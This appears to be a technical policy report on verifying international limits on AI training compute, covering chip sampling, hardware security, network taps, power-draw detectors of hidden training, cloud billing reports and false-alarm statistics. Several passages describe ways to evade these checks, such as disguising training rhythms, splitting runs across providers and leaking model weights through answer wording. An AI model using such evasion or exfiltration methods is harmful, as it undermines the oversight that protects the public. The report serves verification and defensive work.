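Baker and colleagues consider these defences promising but based on rules of thumb, and researchers have done only limited testing of them. Random data order is also incompatible with reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes, because the data can't be shuffled before the model has produced it. As developers move more of their compute to reinforcement learning, this defence covers a smaller share of training.

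### How many chips to check

Suppose a share f of the chips took part in undeclared training, and checking any of those chips would reveal it. If inspectors check n chips at random, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of the chips were misused, inspectors who checked 59 at random would have a probability of 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95%, of finding at least one of them. The table shows how many chips they would need to check for the same probability at other shares, and how long the misused chips would take to reach the EU's threshold.

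| Share misused | H100s misused in the building | Chips to check | Time to 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5 | 59 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 29 | 293 days |
| 5% | 500 | 59 | 1.6 years |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 80 years |

For small shares, the sample size is about three divided by the share. The figure in the bottom row falls to about 2,590 in a building with 10,000 chips, because inspectors wouldn't check the same chip twice. A verifier enforcing a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could reasonably ignore the last two rows. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, 100 chips would reach it in less than ten months, so a sample of 299 would be worthwhile.

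The number of chips that inspectors must sample depends on the share used in the hidden run and hardly at all on the total number of chips. But a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so finding it takes a larger sample. To find a run on 10,000 chips among the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, inspectors would have to check about 6,050, which seems feasible for an international agency.

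The operator might try to rotate the training among many chips so that no chip held the forbidden weights for long. This would probably make the training easier to detect. Suppose a run needs 500 chips at a time, the operator spreads it evenly over all 10,000 for a month, and each chip takes one snapshot a day on average. Each chip would then spend 36 hours on the run, and about 78% of the chips would record at least one incriminating snapshot. Checking two chips would give a 95% chance of catching the operator.

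Shavit considers the possibility that owners could also pool their chips. Pooling makes no difference if inspectors draw one sample from everyone's chips, including those of small owners.

These numbers assume that the check always exposes a misused chip. If it does so only half the time, the sample needed to detect misuse of 5% of the chips rises from 59 to 119. If the operator has found a way to falsify the log on every chip, even checking all of them would not expose the misuse.

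### Six layers, grouped by whom the verifier has to trust

Because any single method might fail, Baker and colleagues propose six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Their early working paper is based on published research and 18 interviews with experts. The table groups the layers by what the verifier would have to rely on.

| Layer | Whom or what the verifier has to trust | How ready it is, according to Baker and colleagues |
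|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The operator's own chips and the companies that made them | Some versions are common, but they are unlikely to withstand a determined state in the current or next generation of chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined | Some could fit existing hardware, but the strongest need redesigned hardware, and analysing the data is an unsolved problem |
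| Analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-execution | Sensors and a small computing cluster that both sides have secured | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain, and states would have to make the sensors and build the clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who are willing to report a breach | Ready to implement, with unclear effectiveness |
| Interviews | The interviewers' ability to notice lies | Simple and with precedents, but of unclear effectiveness |
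| National intelligence | The verifier's own agencies, whose findings other states may doubt | Already in use for other purposes, with unclear effectiveness |

The six layers are not fully independent. The taps and the sensors would both send data to mutually secured chips for analysis, so a trick that defeats re-execution could weaken both. Human sources are more independent of the technical layers and could expose an attempt to get around them, since someone has to design a faulty chip or break a seal.

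Shavit's snapshots belong to the on-chip layer and rely on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware. Chips with secure boot could also issue a signed certificate stating which code and data produced a model. This would give the verifier the most direct view of the work, but the operator holds the chips and can attack them for years. According to Intel figures cited by Baker and colleagues, people found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these technologies. Some flaws are permanent because nobody can change the hardware after manufacture. Replacing the 10,000 H100s would cost $300 million at $30,000 per chip.

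Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate devices that copy data as it passes between chips or servers. A verifier can choose the supplier, and both sides can take some of the taps apart to look for back doors. However, the taps would have to keep only a small random sample of the data because there is so much of it. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, so the example building, with eight chips per server, could produce about 125 terabytes a second. Connections between individual chips carry even more, and their hardware is often proprietary, so taps there would need the manufacturer's cooperation.

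Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are closely related designs that put a security device next to the AI chips. Early versions emphasised a lock that would stop a tamper-proof server from running work that broke the rules. Such a server would be of little use for breaking the rules even in a hidden data centre, whereas an ordinary tap only helps in buildings where inspectors have installed one. But a state would worry that its rival could use the lock to shut down the state's data centres in a crisis. Chip licences that lapse unless someone renews them raise the same worry. One proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

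### On-site inspections and a shared data centre

Inspectors inside the building can compare serial numbers with the registry, look for cables that aren't on the plans, and test whether seals are intact. The International Atomic Energy Agency examines nuclear plants during construction for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for data centres. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host accompany inspectors throughout the visit, which limits spying. But inspectors can't tell what a rack of H100s is computing by looking at it.

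*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes how to account for the computing itself. The data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, and the verifier re-runs part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a breach. If the verifier could account for 95% of the chip time in the example building in a month, the remaining 5% would be 360,000 chip-hours, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is far below the EU's threshold, but a training run that used the unexplained hours every month would reach it in under 20 months.

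The separate data centre in Harack and colleagues' scheme could serve this purpose. A shared data centre would allow checks of the actual training, but only if the operator brings its weights, code and data there. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted facility "a tall order". Physical inspections need much less new technology and could begin sooner, but they put foreign officials next to the operator's machines and reveal mostly facts about equipment.

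Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of a facility for checking declared work. The verifier would supply and guard the computers, so that it could trust the results. The operator would guard the room around them, block radio signals, search people as they left and limit what information came out. Neither side would have to trust the other's guards, though someone could still bribe the guards.

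The facility also needs suitable chips. A rival may suspect a back door in the hardware if the facility uses the operator's type of chip, but using a different type introduces rounding differences that make the comparison less exact. Software can imitate the original chip on trusted hardware, but one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees put the computing overhead at around 10,000 times, so this would work only for very small pieces of a run.

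### Keeping weights and code secret

At two bytes each, the example model's weights fit on a single portable disk, and the code and data may be more valuable to a rival. Any scheme to protect confidentiality therefore has to limit both what inspectors see and how much they can take away.

The simplest way to limit the information leaving a shared data centre is to release only a pass or fail for each segment. For 59 segments that is 59 bits, compared with 4.8 trillion bits for the weights. But inspectors may need more than a pass or fail to understand why a segment failed. Human auditors can design new tests when something looks odd, but they remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, since someone could wipe their memory afterwards, although it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

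Hashes reveal very little by themselves, so the chips can store them and the verifier can collect them during the run. However, someone who suspected that a customer had sent a particular short request could confirm it by hashing that request and looking for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

A chip feature called Confidential Computing could make a separate building unnecessary. The operator and the verifier each encrypt their material, and the chip decrypts it only for a program that both have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has used a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. The pilot is encouraging for cooperation between a government and a company, but rival states would again both need to trust the chip.

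Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) explains that this is harder for training than for inference, because the proof must also cover the calculation of each update, the values that the training algorithm stores between updates, and the random selection of data.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of this work by checking only the finished model. The developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then chooses test sequences, and the proof covers a forward pass over them. Because the proof doesn't cover the training itself, the resources it needs don't depend on how long the training took, but a verifier also can't use it to work out how many operations the training used. It would therefore be more useful for a rule about a model's properties than for a compute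 threshold.

### Checking declared inference

If the operator declares that the building only answers customers' requests, the verifier can re-run a sample of those requests instead of training segments. It picks requests at random, runs the declared model on them with the same random seeds on a trusted server, and compares the tokens with those in the original answers. A match indicates that the declared model produced the answer. To show that the chips had no time left for training, the verifier would also have to compare the number of answers with the number that 10,000 H100s could produce.

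Rounding causes trouble here too, because when two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed ways to estimate this legitimate variation. They wanted to catch an attacker who steals a model by hiding its weights in the wording of ordinary answers, but the same check can expose an operator that ran a different model from the one it declared.

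An attacker could spread changes across many answers, altering so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. To detect this, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak evidence across answers. Their method keeps a running score and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. The limit caps the probability that an honest operator will ever set off the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. Their tests covered four models and included an attacker who hides information only where two tokens are nearly tied. The guarantee assumes that honest mismatches are as common in the operator's data centre as in the trusted data used to calibrate the score, so a change of chips or software could invalidate it.

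The verifier also needs to know that the operator has handed over every answer. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose placing a device on the cables between the computers and the outside world. The device hashes everything that passes through and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. The verifier later picks some hashes, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility that reruns the computation. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

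Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because passive splitters in the optical fibres give each side a copy of the signal. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier, and the verifier can confirm that nobody has altered them. The device also changes the timing of the data and overwrites unused fields, since the operator could hide messages in either. When the device needs random numbers, both sides commit to a value before either reveals its own.

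This would make it hard to take a model out of the building, although the operator could still train one there. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with re-execution, the choice of words could leak about 0.1 bits per token. At their assumed rate of 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the 10,000 H100s could leak 2 megabits a second, enough to get the example model's weights out in about 28 days. That assumes the operator controls every answer and the building always runs at full capacity. Operators could reduce the leak by making inference exactly repeatable, which Cankaya and colleagues say is already possible under fixed conditions.

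An operator could also keep the hidden model inside, use it for research and send out only brief conclusions. No limit on bandwidth can prevent this completely. The design also assumes that all data leaving the building passes through the device, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden cables and transmitters. Nobody has built such a device yet, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

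### What cloud providers can report

An operator that rents its chips to other companies can use its billing records to tell the verifier who paid, how many chips of each type they rented, where, and for how long. It can also report whether the chips had the fast connections that large training runs need, all without examining anyone's code. But it may not be able to see the weights or data, especially if the customer encrypts them, so its report gives only an upper limit on that customer's training compute.

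A developer could stay out of these reports by splitting a run between providers. For example, it might rent 2.5 million H100-hours from each of three providers. At 40% utilisation, each share would be about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the total about 1.07 × 10^25. If providers reported only customers who could exceed 10^25 FLOP at that utilisation, none of the three would report this developer. With a reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP, or about 700,000 H100-hours, the developer would need at least eleven providers to avoid being reported. Providers should report chip types and hours, and the regulator should convert these into H100-equivalents and add them up.

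The regulator needs to know that the three customers are really one developer before it can add the right figures together. A developer could rent through subsidiaries or resellers, so providers would have to identify the ultimate owner, much as banks do. The regulator can use the sum to decide which developers to question, but it shouldn't treat the sum as one training run, because the developer may have trained several models or spent most of the hours on inference.

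The developer's record and the chip logs can then link the parts of a run. If the developer trained at one provider for a month and continued at another, the second provider's chips would start from weights that were already trained. The developer would have to show where those weights came from, and their hash should match that of the final checkpoint at the first provider. If the providers' chips trained the model at the same time, the weights in their logs should match after each exchange of updates.

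Some providers will have reasons not to report. Google, for example, rents out chips and also trains its own models, so someone else would have to check what it reports about its own use. Baker and colleagues suggest that a provider's reports could help settle who is to blame for a breach. A provider that reports a suspicious customer directs attention to that customer, while one that stays silent may be complicit. It may also have been careless, and a regulator would need more evidence to tell the difference. A provider in a country outside the agreement has no duty to report, so the parties have a reason to keep large stocks of chips out of such countries.

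## Detecting training that was not declared

A verifier can confirm that declared work happened by re-running samples of it, but the operator may also do work that it never declares. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 H100s says that it uses them only to answer customers' requests. It keeps honest records of those requests, but also trains a model in the time left over. Every request that the verifier re-runs will match the records, so the verifier needs evidence from outside those records to find the training. One obvious source is electricity use, because a chip can't calculate without drawing power.

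Researchers published several experiments on detecting undeclared training in 2026. In most, they tried to recognise training from the chips' power use, and in one they tried to work out how many operations the chips could have done. Recognising training has worked much better so far.

### The rhythm of a training run

Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as many operations as inference because of the backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that this physically limits how well training can be disguised, since extra operations take extra energy.

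Training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, but a power meter doesn't measure how much text the chips process. A busy inference service can use as much energy as a training run. Chips that generate text also use a lot of energy fetching weights from memory, so the energy ratio may be quite different from three to one.

The pattern of power use over time is more useful. During the weight update, a chip is mostly waiting for data from memory, so its power use briefly drops. Chips in a large cluster also use less power while they exchange results at the end of each step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses figures from earlier measurements, in which power falls by about 30% during the exchange and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. In the example building, the load would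 rise and fall by two or three megawatts each time. Grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

In a service with many customers, requests arrive at irregular times and the servers add and remove them at every step, so power use rises and falls a lot but at no particular frequency.

### Reading the chip's own counters

In April 2026, Ansari reported that classifiers had identified AI training on cooperative users' machines with 95% accuracy, but that nobody had systematically tested them on users who disguised their work. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June.

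Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Collecting these once a second doesn't slow the chip down, and it reveals nothing about the weights or data. More detailed profiling tools can make a job take more than ten times as long. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

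They then built a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees and labels each 30-second stretch as training or not. It labelled 98.2% of stretches correctly, missing about 1% of the training and wrongly labelling about 3% of other work as training. It also worked on GPU models it had not learnt from, with at least 99% accuracy on undisguised work.

Nearly half of the training runs, 421, were disguised. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. The results on disguises absent from the classifier's training data matter most, since a real operator would invent its own. Accuracy on these averaged 92.2% across the 20 families of disguise, but fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest, which exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked. After it was retrained on examples of the hardest disguises, the classifier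 detected them all.

A verifier therefore has good reason to keep its classifier secret and to update it often. A regulator could probably do this, but it would be harder between rival states, since each would want to examine the other's equipment.

Training spread over several chips was easier to recognise, even when disguised, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because any run large enough to matter needs many chips. But the largest set-up had eight chips, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about a cluster of thousands.

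If the 3% false-alarm rate held in the example building, about 300 of its chips would look suspicious at any moment even if the operator were honest. The verifier could reduce false alarms by combining readings over time, unless the classifier kept misclassifying the same kind of customer request.

All these results assume that the counter readings are accurate. A cloud provider checking a tenant can often rely on them, because the provider controls the machine. This would help detect a developer who splits a run between several providers, since each provider could report whether the chips it rented out had been used for training. But an operator who owns the chips could make the software report false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing this would require a protected way of reading the counters, signed messages that nobody can replace or replay, and monitoring software that the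 operator can't swap for a version less likely to flag training. No one has yet built all of this to a standard that a rival state would trust.

### Putting a sensor on the power cable

A verifier who measures the current in a chip's supply cables doesn't have to trust the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the supply cables of a single H200 and measured the changing current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

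The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Almost all the useful information lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy stayed above 92% at every lower sampling rate tested, down to about 38,000 measurements a second, so a much cheaper instrument might be good enough.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 examples of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each kind of disguise after leaving that kind out of its training data. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three kinds and between 48% and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the weight update raised the fourth figure to at least 98%, but they designed the rule after they knew which disguise evaded the classifier, so it might do worse against a new one.

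The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. At those rates, a run of 10^25 FLOP that would take the example building 29 days would instead take 41 to 95 days. The delay would give the verifier more time to notice the run and require the operator to use the chips for longer.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses the same kind of signal to check whether a chip is doing its declared work. The verifier records the signal while the chip does each kind of declared work and later flags anything that looks different, instead of teaching a program to recognise training. This way, the verifier doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise its training. The operator has to make its hidden work look like the declared work, which is presumably harder than making it look unlike training.

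Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 chip. The declared work consisted of a small language model generating text, the same model reading prompts, and the chip sitting idle. A program that had learnt only from recordings of this declared work flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows for each kind of hidden training. Kimpson then ran the program continuously on a day of recordings that included 188 usable episodes of training hidden among declared inference, the shortest lasting about five seconds. It detected all 188, with a median delay of three seconds.

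The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time and ran declared inference for only about half an hour. The monitor raised no alarm in that half hour, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. The model also had only 168 million parameters, and the operator didn't adapt its methods to the monitor.

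The method depends heavily on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. A verifier would soon notice that fault, but if the operator interferes with the recordings, the monitor may raise no alarm during hidden training. Kimpson recommends that the verifier control the recording, spread it over several days, and then test the monitor on known training work. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may have been harmless.

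Kimpson tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The two studies used different sampling rates and a different mix of work, so the results aren't a fair comparison of the methods, but they are a good reason to doubt that 97% accuracy on one laboratory's recordings would carry over to a data centre.

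The verifier would need sensors on all 10,000 chips in the example building, because an operator can see which chips have sensors and train on the others. Inspectors who read logs can instead choose a random sample of chips after the work is done.

### One meter for the whole building

A single meter where electricity enters the building would be far cheaper to install and guard. But its signal would be much less clear, because it would record only the total electricity used by the chips, the cooling and everything else.

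Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated what such a meter would record. In their model, one large job takes 90% of the building's computing power, and several small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The verifier has to tell whether the large job is training or inference.

The power fluctuations in a real training run drift in frequency, so a verifier can't rely on finding a peak at one fixed frequency. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and one overheating processor or congested cable changes the timing for the whole cluster. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research. They divide five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency in each piece. They then search for a strong fluctuation whose frequency changes only slowly from one piece to the next,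 and report training if it is stronger than almost any that inference produces.

The limit was set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows without a large training run, or about three a day. At that setting, the method detected at least 96% of the undisguised runs, even when the rhythm varied a lot. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm varied moderately. In one set of simulations, the method found the main run every time, even when that run made up only a fifth of the load.

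The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An electricity company's billing records usually cover periods of 15 minutes or more, so they would be useless for this purpose, though they may still help to find the building.

Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only one worked often, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. But a run lasts for weeks, so the verifier can combine weak evidence from many windows. A test that did this over 24 hours caught 87% of these runs, with the chance of a false alarm over the whole period limited to 0.1%.

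The verifier caught 87% of the runs on the first day. This test would have flagged almost none of the rest, however long it ran, because for nearly all of them the evidence did not build up over time.

Disguised runs needed more compute to reach the same result, because they learnt less from each operation. In small-scale training, the form of concealment that sometimes escaped detection needed 93% more compute, or 81% more after Kimpson and colleagues had tuned the settings. A weaker form, which the test always exposed within six hours, needed 267% more. At 93%, a model that would normally take the example building 29 days to train would take about 56. Kimpson and colleagues measured these increases on a model with 30 million parameters, a ten-thousandth of the size of the example model, and the increase at full scale could be larger or smaller.

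The simulation is a larger source of doubt. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the model of inference, and they haven't compared it with readings from a real data centre. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, honest operators will set off more alarms. Large batches of identical requests, for example, might produce a cycle much like training's.

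The cycles of a large run may also be slower than those the method searches for, which last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. If the example model processed 4 million tokens in each step, the building would take about 1.8 seconds per step, which is within the range. But developers of large models have used batches of 16 million tokens or more, which would take over seven seconds. The verifier could search for slower cycles, but this would require analysing longer pieces of the recording, and nobody has yet reported how well that works.

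### How much computing a power reading can rule out

If a rule forbids all training in a building, the verifier may only need to detect it. But in many buildings the rules will allow some training, such as fine-tuning or runs below a threshold. The detectors would flag these permitted runs too, so the verifier would also have to find out how much computing took place.

In principle, the verifier could estimate the number of operations by dividing the energy used by the energy per operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this on Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. They found that the energy per operation varies too much for the method to work. It changed by a factor of 13.5 with the number format, and by a factor of almost two with the numbers being multiplied.

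An honest operator's work might be at the high-energy end of this range, so the verifier has to accept a fairly high reading. If the declared work used less energy than that, the operator could use the difference for hidden work. Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest number of hidden operations consistent with the power readings, divided by the number of operations the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format over the same period. If β is 0.5, an operator could hide work equal to half the machine's capacity.

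Both energy and time limit the hidden work:

β = the smaller of [h × (r_high − r_low) + e] / r_hidden and (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. e allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws when it isn't calculating, expressed per operation of capacity. γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to that of the declared work's format.

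For declared work in 16-bit format, Kimpson and colleagues measured an r_high of 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), an r_low of 1.10 and an r_hidden of 0.51. From their measurements, e is about 0.13. Hidden work in 8-bit integers can run twice as fast, so γ is 2. The worst case for the verifier is a declared workload that uses 42% of capacity. The energy limit is then (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51, or about 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2, which is also 1.16. In theory, the operator could therefore hide about 16% more operations than the machine can do in the declared format.

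This figure already assumes that the verifier has confirmed the number format of the declared work. It is probably too pessimistic in other ways, because it uses the energy needed to multiply zeros, which would train nothing, and assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the operator at once. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity without raising the total energy above that of an honest run. The true worst case for their set-up therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

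The range of energy per operation may be wider in a data centre declared for inference. The measurements covered dense calculations, in which memory accounts for little of the energy, and chips that generate text use memory much more heavily.

Extra checks can reduce β. Re-running the declared work on the verifier's own chips narrows the range for that work and reduces β to 0.34. This works only if the verifier also knows how fast the operator's chips were running, and no trustworthy way to measure that speed is ready for use. Without that information, β stays at about 1. If the verifier can also assume that hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two kinds of realistic language-model calculation, β falls to 0.071. A narrower estimate of the power used for anything other than calculation reduces it further, to 0.059.

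The last two steps depend partly on assumptions about what the operator is hiding, and the verifier can't check those assumptions with a meter. The value of 0.059 is therefore better read as the result of a favourable case than as the accuracy verifiers can expect.

### Power readings and a limit in FLOP

The table applies these values to the 10,000 H100s, which could do 2.56 × 10^25 operations in 30 days at full speed in 16-bit format. The table is only a rough guide, because the values come from single A100s and Kimpson and colleagues have no version of the formula for a whole data centre.

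| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden operations possible in 30 days | Time to hide 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 10 days |
| The same, with hidden work in 16-bit format | 0.66 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 18 days |
| Re-execution and trustworthy chip speeds, with hidden work in any format | 0.34 | 8.7 × 10^24 | 34 days |
| All the added checks and assumptions | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 6.5 months |

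Power readings alone can't show that the building stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for even a month. The 0.41 that Kimpson and colleagues hid in practice would come to about 1.05 × 10^25 operations. The top row overstates the danger under EU law, because the AI Act doesn't count integer operations. Kimpson and colleagues also expect a hidden frontier run to use 16-bit numbers, which would make the second row more relevant. But H100s can also train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, so a verifier couldn't safely rely on that expectation.

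With all the added checks, the operator would need more than six months to hide 10^25 operations, which may be long enough for other methods to expose the run. A treaty limit of 10^24 operations would be much harder to enforce, since the operator could hide that many in about 20 days even with those checks.

Training above the legal threshold is also easier to hide in a larger data centre, because β is a share of capacity while the threshold is a fixed number of operations. At a β of 0.059, a site with about 66,000 H100s could hide 10^25 operations in a month. To have the same assurance everywhere, a verifier would need better measurements at the largest sites.

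Recognising training can sometimes help to measure it. If reliable sensors showed that no more than 500 chips had been used for training during the month, the verifier could multiply 500 by the length of the month and the top speed of each chip. This would give an upper limit of about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit format, which doesn't depend on the energy per operation. The method only works if the sensors are close enough to the chips to show which ones were training.

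For these reasons, a ban on all training in certain buildings would be easier to check with power readings than a limit on how much training takes place. An agreement could name some data centres as inference-only and confine training to others, where the verifier would re-run samples of the work. Operators would lose some flexibility, since many move chips between training and inference as demand changes.

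### Smoothed power, loose timing and reinforcement learning

Operators may remove the training rhythm from a building's power draw even if they aren't trying to hide anything, because sudden swings of several megawatts are bad for the grid. A battery or similar store can supply extra power during each busy phase and recharge during the quiet one. With a large enough store, a meter at the building's entrance would show an almost flat line. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate this kind of storage, but when they removed at least 90% of the signal around the training rhythm, detection fell to between 45% and 63%.

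The verifier could move the meter to the chips' side of the energy store, or measure the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store is inside the server racks, the sensors would have to go there too, which would remove most of the advantage of having a single meter. An agreement would help if it required operators to declare any smoothing equipment and leave a place for a meter between it and the chips.

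Asynchronous training is harder to detect with a facility meter. Groups of chips exchange results without all waiting for one another, so their cycles may blur together in the building's total. Kimpson and colleagues exclude asynchronous training from their claims. Sensors on individual chips might still work, because each chip that trains must do backward passes or weight updates. Training spread over several sites need not be asynchronous within each site. If the sites combine their results only once an hour but the chips at each one work in step, a meter there could pick up the usual rhythm.

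Reinforcement learning may be the hardest kind of training to detect in the long run, because much of its computation is inference. None of the undisguised training runs in these experiments used it, so there is no direct evidence of how well the detectors would work on it.

Suppose the 300-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of practice answers, and the 10,000 H100s reach 5% of their top speed when generating text and 40% when training. Generating the answers takes about 14 days, and training once on the best tenth of them takes about half a day. A perfect detector would classify more than 95% of that time as inference, although all of the work was part of training.

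If the same chips generate the answers and learn from them, a sensor on each chip has a reasonable chance of detecting the learning phases. Kimpson's monitor caught hidden training episodes of about five seconds, though with a far smaller model. But developers can also use one group of chips to generate answers and another to update the weights. The first group then runs only forward passes, and even a perfect reading of its power use wouldn't distinguish it from a group serving customers.

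The verifier would have to look at where the text goes. Answers for customers leave the data centre while practice answers stay inside, so the verifier could compare how much text is generated with how much is sent out. This comparison would be imprecise because reasoning models write many intermediate steps that customers never receive, and an operator's own staff may use the model too. The verifier could also check how often the chips receive new weights. A model that serves customers can keep the same weights for weeks, but chips that generate practice answers need new weights each time training updates the model. A full set of weights for the example model is about 600 gigabytes, and a verifier with taps on the network could look for transfers of that size.

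## Deciding whether an alarm is a breach

Suppose the power meter at the building with 10,000 H100s records a pattern typical of a training run, but the operator insists that its chips only answered customers' requests that day. Before accusing the operator, the verifier has to consider how often such alarms are false and find out whether this one is.

### How often a flagged facility is cheating

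With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, Kimpson and colleagues' simulated facility meter would raise about three false alarms a day at a compliant data centre. Their 24-hour test did much better, catching 87% of the best-disguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

Even this test can't settle the matter if cheating is rare. Suppose the verifier tests 1,000 facilities for a day and one of them is hiding a training run. The test has an 87% chance of flagging that facility, and on average it also flags about one of the 999 honest ones. The probability that a flagged facility is cheating is therefore

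(0.87 × 0.001) / (0.87 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47

The operator is slightly more likely to be honest than not. The result depends heavily on how common cheating is, and nobody knows that.

| Share of facilities that are cheating | Probability that a flagged facility is cheating |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% |

A verifier can start from a higher estimate of the probability of a breach if it already has reason to suspect one, such as chips missing from the registry. This causes trouble between rival states. A government that distrusts its rival will treat the alarm as near proof, while the accused government will point to the false-alarm rate, and both may be reasoning correctly from their own initial estimates. It would help if the states agreed in advance on what happens after an alarm.

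Repeating the test every day also produces more false alarms. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate per day, an honest facility has a 31% chance of at least one in a year, so about 300 of the 999 honest facilities would be flagged. A single alarm in a year of testing would therefore be very weak evidence of a breach. Repeated alarms would be stronger evidence, because a hidden run that the test can detect should trigger it day after day. However, something regular in the operator's honest work could do the same.

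### A second check

Suppose the verifier follows up each alarm with a second check that detects 90% of hidden training and wrongly flags 1% of honest facilities. If the two checks' errors are independent, a facility that fails both is about 99% likely to be cheating.

But the mistakes may be related. Large batches of identical requests, for instance, might trigger false alarms from both the building's meter and the sensors on the chips' power cables. If half of the meter's false alarms came from work that always triggered the second check too, the probability of a breach after two alarms would be only 61%. Reducing the second check's own false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would barely change this.

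The second check should therefore rely on something other than power use, such as re-running a sample of the declared requests or interviewing the technicians. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a similar practice at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA compares what a state reports with what inspectors collect and with other information, such as news reports and trade data. Krawec thinks the system works because of this cross-checking. Cross-checking works less well when the sources share an origin, for example when a newspaper story comes from the same intelligence agency that supplied the tip.

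Requiring two failed checks also lets more cheating through. In this example, the verifier would catch 78% of hidden runs instead of 87%. If a flagged facility passes an independent second check, there is still an 8% chance that it is cheating, about 80 times the original figure, so the verifier should keep watching it for a while.

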